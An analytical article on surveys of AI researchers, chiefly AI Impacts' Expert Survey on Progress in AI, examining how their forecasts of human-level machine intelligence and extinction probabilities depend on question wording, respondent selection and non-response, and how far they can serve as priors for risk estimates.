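# Surveys of AI researchers as starting points for forecasts of AI and existential risk

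## The surveys, what they ask and what they have found

Surveys of AI researchers ask people who publish on machine learning when machines will be able to do everything human workers do, and how likely advanced AI is to end in catastrophe. The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Journalists and policy analysts quote the results, and people who estimate existential risk often start from a survey figure and adjust it.

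Forecasters start from surveys of AI researchers because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. Suppose an official has to divide a budget between AI safety and pandemic preparedness, and wants the probability of an AI catastrophe this century. She can adopt the number that researchers give. She can also build an explicit model, which computes a forecast from stated assumptions and data, for example by extending a trend line or multiplying a chain of conditional probabilities. The survey and the model may well produce very different numbers, and she then has to decide which to start from and how far to adjust it toward the other.

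In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology, Grace accepts that trustworthy quantitative models are better where they exist. Where they do not, she argues, officials will still make large bets on the future, and the guesses of many relatively well-informed people are often better than the officials' own unacknowledged guesses. She sees little reason to think the survey forecasts are highly reliable, and advises readers to treat them as rough estimates that need closer study. How much weight the surveys deserve therefore depends largely on whether this field has any trustworthy models, and on how far wrong the researchers' guesses are likely to be.

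### Terms

A prior is the probability that a person starts from before weighing further evidence. The choice of prior matters because evidence multiplies the starting odds and does not wipe them out:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of seeing the evidence if the event is coming ÷ chance of seeing it if not)

Suppose the official finds evidence that is twice as likely to appear in a world heading for an AI catastrophe as in one that is not. If she started with a 5% probability of catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 19, her odds rise to 2 to 19, or about 9.5%. If she started at 10%, she ends at about 18%, and if she started at 50%, at about 67%. Only a great deal of evidence would bring these three figures close together, and little is available on AI catastrophe.

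Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about one in five of them happen. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on Monday and 30% on Tuesday, and it rains only on Monday, her squared errors are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, and her Brier score is their average, 0.065. Someone who says 50% every day scores 0.25 whether or not it rains.

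Neither measure helps directly with extinction. Nobody will be left to score the forecasts if it happens, and the scores will barely separate the forecasters if it doesn't. If a period passed without extinction, someone who had given it a 5% chance would score 0.0025, and someone who had given it 0.1% would score 0.000001. Both scores are nearly perfect, though the first person thought the danger fifty times as great. Evidence on the accuracy of AI researchers therefore has to come from questions that do resolve, such as when a machine will first perform a particular task.

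The same difficulty explains the interest in superforecasters, generalist forecasters chosen for proven accuracy on short-term questions. The name comes from the geopolitical forecasting tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped run in the 2010s. Most superforecasters know far less about machine learning than ESPAI respondents. They do have a track record, but it covers events months rather than decades away.

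Two milestones recur throughout the surveys. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is the point at which every occupation could be fully automated. Both definitions concern what is feasible, so a hospital that keeps human nurses because patients prefer them would not delay either date. Respondents put the two dates half a century or more apart, though one might expect them to be close because occupations consist of tasks.

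An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. The closest ESPAI question does not use the term. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard University, reproduces the 2023 wording, which asks for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or "similarly permanent and severe ...". A headline about a 5% chance of extinction leaves out disempowerment, which includes a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control over what happens to them.

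### Polls before 2016

People have polled AI researchers about these matters for half a century. In 1972, Donald Michie, one of the founders of AI research in Britain, surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists. Most respondents expected machines with adult human intelligence in 20 years, 50 years or later. Michie also asked about the risk of intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs. About half of the respondents called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. In 2006, the organisers of a Dartmouth College conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that gave AI its name asked when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. 41% of respondents said "more than 50 years" and another 41% said "never". Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom polled 35 participants at an Oxford conference in 2011. The median estimate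 was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050.

Polls like these reached small groups, and the conference polls reached only people who had chosen to attend. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom tried to improve on them by surveying four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of some 550 people, 170 answered, including 29 from the most-cited list. Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. This is a much lower bar than ESPAI's definition, which requires machines to do every task, and more cheaply, so the two surveys' dates are not directly comparable. They asked each person for the years by which the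 probability of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The median year for 50% was 2040 across all respondents and 2050 among the 29. Respondents also gave, on average, roughly a one-in-three chance that the long-run effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad.

Reviewers still cite the poll that Müller and Bostrom published in 2016. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, names it as an example of expert elicitation. But the poll is weak evidence of what AI researchers think. Only 29 of its respondents were leading researchers, and many of the other 141 attended conferences on general AI because they already took the idea seriously. AI Impacts designed its own survey to avoid that kind of selection.

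### How AI Impacts runs a survey

For each round, AI Impacts lists everyone who published at certain leading venues and looks for their email addresses. In 2016 and 2022 it used the conferences NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added the conferences ICLR and AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which raised the number of people contacted to about 20,000. Publishing at one of these venues is the only test of expertise, so a first-year doctoral student who is fourth author on one paper gets the same invitation as the head of a famous laboratory.

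Each author receives a short announcement, then a personal invitation, then many reminders. The invitation is deliberately vague. In 2023 it described the subject as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, so that people who worry about catastrophe would have no special reason to take part. AI Impacts also pays respondents, and Grace describes sending $50 each to some 2,000 people across many countries and banking systems. She has tried different amounts over the years to see what raises the response rate. The FAQ gives a rate of 15% for 2023 and argues that this is typical or high for such a survey, but it is not known how the other 85% would have answered.

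The questionnaire takes about a quarter of an hour, which is too short for one person to answer everything AI Impacts wants to ask, so the software randomly selects which questions each respondent sees. Most individual questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents, and because the selection is random, each smaller group is an unbiased sample of all who took part. Only about a quarter of respondents answered the question about catastrophe within a hundred years because the rest received one of two other versions, but some readers concluded that the rest had skipped it. By AI Impacts' count, 97% of respondents answered some version of one of the two question types that mention extinction, and 95% answered some version of the other. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it.

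AI Impacts also uses random assignment to test its own wording. For several topics, it wrote two or more versions of the same question, gave them to different people and compared the answers. Wording had affected answers in the early rounds, so Grace kept all the versions in later ones. Before launch, test respondents went through the questions and said aloud what they thought each one meant.

For questions about dates, respondents are randomly assigned to one of two groups and stay in it for the whole survey. Respondents in the fixed-probabilities group give the year, or the number of years from now, at which the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Those in the fixed-years group give the chance that HLMI will exist by each of three set times, including ten and twenty years from now. Either way, each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50%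 by 2050 and 90% by 2100.

The analysts fit a smooth curve through each respondent's three points, which gives that person's probability for every year. They then average all the respondents' curves into a single distribution, called an aggregate forecast. The "50% year" that newspapers print is the year in which this average curve reaches 50%, which may differ from the year the typical respondent gave.

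Catastrophe questions are simpler, since each respondent enters a single number. About half of the 2023 respondents received the general version, which has no time limit. The others received either a version with a hundred-year limit or one about humans failing to control advanced AI systems. Every respondent also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity, from "extremely good" through neutral to "extremely bad", with human extinction given as the example of "extremely bad". AI Impacts has used this five-way question since 2016. Its "extremely bad" category is broader than the extinction question, since it can include outcomes that a respondent considers neither permanent nor close to extinction.

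Almost all of the questions in the 2023 survey were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes such repetition as a strength of the method, because it can show how experts change their minds after an event such as the release of a new model.

### Results of the four rounds

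The table below gives the main results by year of fieldwork. The catastrophe column shows answers to the general question about extinction or disempowerment, except in 2016, when the survey included the five-way question but not the general one.

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL | Extinction or similar: median | Extinction or similar: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
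| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 5% ("extremely bad" outcome) | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 | 5% | – |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2024 | 1,580 analysed | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 10% | 18.3% |

The 2024 row needs some caution. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them only in September 2026, in a paper with the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Apart from the number of respondents, the figures in that row are those that Portfolio.hu, a Hungarian business news site, reported from the paper. By its account, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, then removed people whom it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. There is one partial check on the catastrophe figure. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, shows a chart from a December 2024 survey that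 he does not name, with quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% for extinction or extreme disempowerment. Portfolio.hu reports that 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and that 26% gave at least 25%, which fits those quartiles almost exactly. (The AI Impacts home page calls the 2024 round the largest survey of AI researchers at its time. That cannot be right beside the 2,778 respondents listed for the year before.)

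*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, describes its HLMI date of 2047 as 13 years earlier than the date from the 2022 survey. But the published date for 2022 is 2059, which is 12 years later than 2047. A gap of 13 years implies 2060, the year the news site DailyAI gave for the 2022 forecast when it covered the paper. Rounding would explain the difference if the average curve crossed 50% near the turn of a year, but that is a guess. An error of one year is trivial in a forecast on which individual respondents differ by many decades.

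The aggregate forecast put HLMI 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away at the end of 2024. Eight years of that 27-year drop are due to the passage of time, and the other 19 are revision. Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast date moved only two years earlier, although deep learning advanced a great deal in that period and GPT-3 was released. It moved 12 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that AI Impacts describes as an eventful fourteen months and that included the release of ChatGPT. It moved another five years earlier in the next round. The survey also expanded from two venues to six between 2022 and 2023, so the respondents in those two rounds were not drawn from quite the same population. The revisions alone do not show whether the new, earlier dates are more accurate.

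The FAOL date moved less regularly. It moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in the next survey and another 18 years earlier in the one after that. Dates that far off depend on the far end of the fitted curves, where small differences in people's answers can shift the crossing point by decades, so it would be a mistake to read much into any one of these moves. Choosing a prior is still awkward, because the 2024 respondents gave 2042 or 2098, depending on the question, for what sounds like nearly the same event, and anyone who quotes only one of those dates is making a large choice for the reader.

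Respondents also thought HLMI and FAOL might come well before the 50% years. In 2023 the aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037. Grace and colleagues also report at least a 50% chance by 2028 for several narrower milestones, including an AI system that can build a payment-processing site from scratch without human help.

### What the catastrophe figures mean

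The median of 5% has lasted longer in public debate than any other result. It appeared in 2016 on the five-way question, and again in 2022 and 2023 on both that question and the general extinction question. In 2023 the different extinction questions gave medians of 5% or 10%. Grace concludes from this only that the median researcher puts at least a 5% chance on extinction or something similar. She uses it mainly to rebut the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried. The exact number hardly matters for that purpose, but it matters more to someone who uses 5% in a risk calculation.

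In 2023 the mean was 16.2% and the median 5% among the 1,321 people who answered the general version. Half of the respondents gave 5% or less, so they contributed at most 2.5 points to the mean. The other half contributed at least 13.7 points, so their answers averaged at least 27%. No large group of researchers clustered around either the mean or the median. Many think the danger is small, and a sizeable group put it at about one in six or higher.

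The doubling of the median to 10% in 2024 probably overstates how much concern grew. People tend to give probabilities in round numbers, so a median is usually 5% or 10% and seldom in between. It can jump from one to the other if only a few respondents in every hundred move from just below 10% to 10%. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In 2024, the share was 51% across the three versions of the extinction question combined. The mean, which depends on every answer, rose by about two percentage points.

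The middle half of respondents in Hanania's chart gave estimates from 1% to 25%, and a quarter gave higher ones, up to 100%. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything, but researchers can disagree this widely while most of them still refuse to rule catastrophe out. On the five-way question in 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists still gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least 5% to an extremely good one.

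The answers also don't support a single policy programme. Portfolio.hu reports that in 2024 AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 34% chose a faster pace than the current one, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. Support for a much slower pace had grown from 5% to 9%, and 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety. Respondents also rated a list of scenarios for the next thirty years. The spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, ranked highest, with 83% calling it a cause for substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Many researchers who give catastrophe a one in ten chance evidently worry more about other things, perhaps because they think those things are nearly certain.

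Other surveys now borrow the extinction question and use the ESPAI answers as a benchmark. Before the Harvard event, the audience's median answer fell in the 40% to 60% band, and the mean was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares these with the researchers' median of 5% and mean of 16.2%, and gives several reasons for the gap. The audience was self-selected and came from a different population, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys. The organisers had also replaced AI Impacts' fill-in blank with a choice of bands and added a parenthesis about "unimpeded" development to the question. No one can tell from the two sets of answers how much of the gap is due to the different respondents and how much to the changes in the question.

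## How much the answers change with the wording

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to different versions of a question, so a large difference between the groups' answers is probably due to the wording. Comparing the groups' answers measures how much a survey figure depends on how the question was worded.

### Every task or every occupation

The survey's dates change most with wording when the question asks about full automation of labor (FAOL) instead of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The gap between the two dates was 77 years in 2016, more than a century in 2022, 69 years in 2023 (2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL) and, on the reported figures, 56 years in 2024 (2042 and 2098).

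Such a gap contradicts the definitions. Machines that can do every task can also do every job made up of those tasks, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, and might arrive slightly earlier, since people also do things that belong to no occupation. Both questions also exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) called the two questions "logically similar" in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, their paper on the 2016 survey.

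In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences in how they asked. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so someone who fears a world war or an economic collapse has a reason to give FAOL a later date. But disruption would have to be very likely to explain the whole gap. If respondents would have given FAOL an 80% chance by 2116 in an undisturbed world, they would have to put the chance of a disruption that prevents it at nearly 40% to arrive at the 50% they actually gave. AI Impacts did not ask how likely they thought such a disruption was, but that would be a gloomy view for a group that is mostly optimistic about HLMI.

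The other difference is that people in the FAOL group first gave dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and for an occupation they named themselves, which they expected to be among the last to become automatable. In 2023 they most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by jobs in science. Someone who has just thought about the job that seems hardest to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs than someone who reads "every task" with no example in mind.

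Questions other than the final FAOL question also produced late dates. In 2016, respondents who had taken their first degree in North America put the automation of AI research 124 years away and HLMI 74 years away. Among those who had taken theirs in Asia, the figures were 109 and 30 years. Taken literally, these answers mean that AI research would be automated decades after machines could do everything AI researchers do.

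A simpler possibility is that many respondents do not take the word "every" literally, and give a date for human-level AI in some looser sense. In a chart of the 2023 forecasts, solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics comes later than HLMI, although it is a single task and HLMI is supposed to cover every task. A comparison in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) is also suggestive. Their 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers used a much easier definition, under which machines need only do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The aggregate forecast reached 50% in 2060. The 2016 forecast, which used the strict definition, reached 50% in 2058 when recalculated by the same method. The comparison is not randomised, since the surveys were three years apart and most of the respondents were different,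 but the much easier definition should have produced an earlier date and did not.

If respondents read HLMI loosely, 2047 is a forecast of something less than HLMI, and the FAOL date may be closer to what both definitions require. Some evidence favors the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, then projected progress forward at the same rate. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI and far from the 93 they gave for FAOL. But areas such as speech recognition do not together cover all human work, and respondents' estimates of past progress are also guesses.

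AI Impacts could test most of these explanations in a future round by adding the sentence about disruption to the FAOL question for half of the respondents, and dropping the questions about single occupations for half. Until someone runs these tests, readers have no good reason to treat either figure as what researchers really think.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

Respondents also give different dates depending on whether they supply the years, as in the fixed-probabilities version, or the probabilities, as in the fixed-years version. (For HLMI the last of the fixed years is 40 years away, and for most other questions it is 50. The 40 was a mistake in an early round, and AI Impacts has kept it for consistency.)

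A consistent forecaster would give matching answers to both versions of the question. If she thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, she should answer "20 years" when asked how long until the chance reaches 50%, and "50%" when asked for the chance within 20 years. In 2023, however, the 875 people who supplied years put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040, while the 837 who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. The published date of 2047 lies between them because AI Impacts combines the two groups.

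Other surveys found the same pattern. In 2016, Grace and colleagues saw an effect in all their prediction questions and in their pilot studies, and the fixed-years version again gave later dates in 2022. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found that the time until HLMI was 57% shorter when respondents supplied the years. They warn that this result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of variables they tested at once, because testing many variables makes it likely that some will look significant by chance. The 2019 result is therefore weak on its own, but chance is unlikely to explain an effect that has gone in the same direction in four surveys.

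Nobody knows which version of the question gives the more accurate forecast. Earlier forecasting research had documented the difference, but Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in it, so they averaged the two inconsistent sets of answers. The average would have been different if AI Impacts had written a third version.

Wording also affects comparisons between surveys. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, which produces earlier dates, so part of the gap between their date of 2040 and the first ESPAI's 2061 may come from the form of the question. Comparisons within ESPAI are safer because AI Impacts has used both versions in every round. The longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was still shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of about 37 years, so researchers did come to expect HLMI sooner. But the change of wording moved the date by 17 years, more than it moved in the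 fourteen months between those rounds, when ChatGPT was released.

### The versions of the extinction question

The probabilities of catastrophe seem to vary much less with the wording. The table below compares the 2023 answers to the three versions of the extinction question with the answers to the five-way question, which nearly everyone answered.

| Question (2023) | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
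|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment, any AI advance | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, through loss of control | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, any AI advance, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect of HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

Grace's main inference from these figures, in the AI Impacts FAQ, is sound. If the typical researcher gives a 5% chance to a catastrophe within a hundred years, they must give at least 5% to one at any time. If they give 10% to a catastrophe through loss of control, they must give at least 10% to a catastrophe from AI in general. The median is at least 5% in every version of the question, so the result doesn't depend on AI Impacts having chosen one particular wording.

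The figures give less reason to think that people read the question carefully. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so that version should have drawn lower answers than the general one, but it drew slightly higher ones. The difference between 47% and 51% is small enough to be chance in groups of this size. But the 2022 survey had the same pattern, with medians of 5% for the general version and 10% for loss of control, in groups of about 150 people. People often judge a specific story more likely than the broader category that contains it, because the story is easier to picture, and that may have happened here. The hundred-year limit lowered the answers a little. It need not have lowered them much, since a person who expects HLMI within decades will probably expect any catastrophe within the century too.

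The means also differ widely, which the medians don't show. The mean was 16.2% on the general extinction question and 9% for an "extremely bad" outcome on the five-way question. The second figure should be higher, because "extremely bad" covers more outcomes than extinction and respondents to the five-way question had to assume that HLMI will exist. Perhaps people assign less probability to the worst outcome when they have to divide 100% among five, four of which are not disasters. Someone who uses the mean in a risk calculation will get nearly twice the risk from the general question as from the five-way one.

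The five-way question has not always produced a median of 5% for "extremely bad" either. When Zhang and colleagues asked it in 2019, the median was 2%. Their 373 respondents came from the same two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2016 and 2022, but most of them saw the easier definition of HLMI.

The three versions of the extinction question share some features, so their agreement doesn't show how answers would change if those features were different. All three ask for a percentage. They also all combine extinction with disempowerment, so comparing them can't show how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. Grace suspects that the share is low, because some respondents wrote about other kinds of disaster in their comments, and AI researchers seem to her to talk more about those.

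### Rare events and "1 in X"

Ezra Karger and colleagues, who ran a forecasting tournament on existential risks in 2022, tested a different way of asking on college graduates with no special knowledge of AI. Some of the graduates first read examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then estimated the risk from AI in the form "1 in X". According to Grace and colleagues, these estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of the other graduates. A reduction of six orders of magnitude would turn 5%, or 1 in 20, into 1 in 20 million.

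People who rarely deal with small probabilities may use "5%" to mean "very unlikely", and may accept a number thousands of times smaller if the form suggests one. If AI researchers do the same, it would severely undermine the survey. Agreement among versions of the question that all ask for percentages could not rule this out.

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace argues that a respondent who believed the chance was 0.0001% but felt she had to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, and that it is hard to see how she would get to 5. Grace also finds it implausible that the many answers of 10% or 50% were confused attempts to express a tiny number. She knows of only one experiment that has found the effect, and thinks that even if others confirm it, the answers in the "1 in X" form might be the less reliable ones. She also expects people who think hard about AI risk to come across examples of rare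 events eventually, so if such examples greatly lowered estimates, these people should give much lower ones. In 2023, the median was 9% among those who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it.

The reply about whole numbers rules out simple rounding, but a scale can influence people's answers in other ways. Someone with no firm view may pick a number that feels low on a scale from 0 to 100, then do the same on a scale that runs to one in many millions. The lightning example could also mislead people by suggesting that the answer should be of similar size. The people who have thought a lot about the subject may have done so because they were already worried, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in their paper. The best reply is about the high answers. In 2023, 47% of those who received the general question gave at least 10%, and most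 of them cannot have meant one in a million.

The experiment is therefore good reason to distrust the low end of the distribution, where Grace herself thinks many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for tiny fractions of a percent. Whether it also undermines the median depends on how researchers would respond to the same treatment. Their quantitative training may make their answers less sensitive to the wording, but that is a guess. AI Impacts could test this cheaply by giving the "1 in X" form to a few hundred randomly chosen respondents.

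### Worries instead of probabilities

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey led by University College London (UCL) that did not ask for probabilities. The team contacted 99,516 AI preprint authors in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team read all 3,718 answers and assigned each to up to three of 51 categories.

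Only 3.4% of answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common concern (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job loss (7.1%). Hype (5.1%) also ranked above existential risk. The 3.4% depends partly on how the team drew its categories, because it counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. A respondent to ESPAI might have had any of these in mind when answering the extinction question. Together, the three categories make up at most 8.4% of answers.

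O'Donovan and colleagues present the result as a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives in the media and in policy. The result is consistent with a median of 5% or 10%, because a person's greatest worry need not be the worst thing she considers possible. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which she can already see around her. ESPAI respondents show the same pattern, rating the spread of false information as a greater concern than powerful AI with badly set goals.

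The UCL team also objects to AI Impacts' question. They think asking for the probability of extinction treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are, and leaves them no room to describe risk in their own terms. This is a fair complaint about anyone who cites the 5% as a summary of what AI researchers care about. Answers to the open question also suggest that extinction is not the first thing most researchers think of, so some of those who write "5%" may be forming an opinion on the spot. But the UCL survey provides no alternative figure for an official who needs a probability, since someone who wrote "fake news" may think the chance of extinction is zero or 20%.

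### A lower threshold for catastrophe

Some much higher figures come from surveys that set a lower threshold for harm. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings with reasons, read each other's reasons and can then revise their ratings. Assuming governments and companies carry on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. False information got 12.8%, though few people would expect it to wipe out humanity.

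A catastrophe in this study meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A single severe hurricane can cost that much. The scale also included harms that are hard to measure, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy, and any one of these harms was enough for an expert to choose the top category. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to these thresholds could move individual risks above or below 10%.

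The Delphi study also compares its results with those from Karger's tournament, which set the threshold at 800 million deaths. The tournament's forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The highest Delphi figure is about sixty times the top of that range. The threshold cannot explain the whole difference, because the tournament also had different participants and took place three years earlier, when AI systems were far weaker. Still, the Delphi threshold was 800 times lower in deaths and had an alternative measured in dollars, which should produce much higher probabilities even if everyone agreed about AI.

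Saeri and colleagues explicitly reject combining such figures into an overall chance of catastrophe. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85%, but the study did not ask about the combined probability, and the outcomes are probably correlated. A single cyberattack, for example, could count under several headings. Comparing the Delphi figures with ESPAI's 5% also doesn't show that experts have become more pessimistic, because the ESPAI question is about the permanent ruin of humanity, which is far worse than a $100 billion loss.

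### The same people three years later

All of these comparisons involve different people, so they cannot show whether one researcher would give the same answer twice. To find out, Zhang and colleagues wrote again in 2019 to all 352 respondents from the 2016 survey. They received 84 replies and could match 49 people's HLMI forecasts to their earlier ones. Each of the 49 answered the same version of the question as before, with the original strict definition. As far as Zhang and colleagues knew, nobody had previously asked the same respondents twice for a forecast of AI progress.

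Between 2016 and 2019, the group's 50% year for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, or from 46 years away to 57. The change was not statistically significant, which means that a shift of this size could easily arise by chance among 49 people whose forecasts vary so widely. It is weak evidence that the group had become more sceptical. It doesn't show that their views had stayed the same, because with so few people even a real shift of a decade or more could go undetected.

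The aggregate date also doesn't show how individual forecasts changed. If half of the 49 respondents had moved their dates 20 years earlier and the other half 20 years later, the group's forecast might hardly have changed. The similar forecasts from the wider field, 2058 from the 2016 respondents and 2060 from the new sample in 2019, are also weak evidence that individual views were steady, because they came mostly from different people.

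Other answers in the 2019 survey suggest that researchers' HLMI dates are only loosely connected to what they expect of particular systems. The 2019 respondents gave earlier dates than the 2016 respondents for 13 of 18 narrower milestones. The date for an AI-written bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, while the date for HLMI barely changed. Zhang and colleagues also found no statistically significant correlation between respondents' dates for HLMI and for the milestones. We would expect these dates to move together if researchers based their HLMI dates on their views about specific abilities, but not if they just picked a distant year that sounded reasonable.

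## Who answers, and whose views are missing

Tests of wording cover only the people who take the survey, who were 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 and about 10% in 2024. If the others hold different opinions, the results have non-response bias and misrepresent the views of the group AI Impacts contacted. AI Impacts may also have contacted the wrong group. That would be a problem even if everyone had replied, so checking for it requires separate evidence.

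### What the missing answers could change

Low response rates are normal for large surveys. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% and the expected rate for a survey with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. The UCL-led survey of AI researchers had a rate of 4%. But a normal rate doesn't make the respondents representative. A reader commenting on Grace's online summary of the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), objected that many AI researchers are not very concerned about the risks, may have left the survey unopened for that reason, and would have answered it differently.

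About 10 of every 100 researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 responded. On Portfolio.hu's figures, 51% of respondents gave extinction or something similar at least a 10% chance. From the survey alone, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 5.1%, if none of the nonrespondents would have given at least a 10% chance, to 95.1%, if all of them would have. Inviting more people would not narrow this range, because its width depends on the response rate and not on the number of respondents.

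Neither extreme is believable. It is more useful to work out how different the non-respondents would have to be to change the published result. For any given probability, such as 10%, the share of the whole invited group that would answer at least that much is:

whole share = (response rate × share among respondents) + (non-response rate × share among non-respondents)

The median drops below 10% when the whole share drops below half. The table applies this to three thresholds.

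| To bring the median below | Respondents who gave at least that much | Non-respondents who would do so must be under |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (2024, extinction questions) | 51% | 49.9% |
| 5% (2023, five-way question) | 58% | 48.6% |
| 1% (2024, extinction questions) | about 75% | about 47% |

The 2024 median of 10% is very fragile, because non-respondents who were only slightly less worried than respondents would pull it just below 10%. The 2023 median would stay at 5% even if the share of people who put the risk at 5% or more were about nine percentage points lower among non-respondents than among respondents. For the 2024 median to fall below 1%, the equivalent gap would have to be about 28 points, with most non-respondents putting the risk below 1% and three-quarters of respondents putting it at 1% or more.

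*Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, also gives a 2024 median of 10%. The 75% in the last row is based only on the lower quartile in Richard Hanania's chart. An error there would matter little, because even if 85% of respondents had given at least 1%, the threshold for non-respondents would move only from 47% to 46%.

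Non-response could also explain the rise in concern between the last two surveys. About 46.5% of respondents gave at least 10% across the three extinction questions in 2023, and 51% did in 2024, while the response rate fell from 15% to 10%. The share would have risen to 51% without any researcher changing their mind if about 27% of the more worried respondents and about 39% of the less worried had stopped answering. That difference is modest, and the published totals don't rule it out.

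### Evidence about the people who did not answer

AI Impacts has looked for bias at each point where a researcher can drop out. It reports that only about 15% of the people who look at the questions leave without answering any, or roughly 490 people in 2023. They can see three pages of questions before they have to answer one, and extinction first comes up on the third. The other 16,700 or so non-respondents never saw a question. A large bias would therefore have to come from how people reacted to the invitation, which did not mention risk.

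Some of the researchers invited may have recognised the senders. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford University, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. Initial response rates were 8% to 9% for every logo. She points out that this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation too. Similar rates are also weak evidence that the logos didn't affect who answered, since a logo could attract worried researchers and put off an equal number of unworried ones. Comparing the answers under each logo would be a better test.

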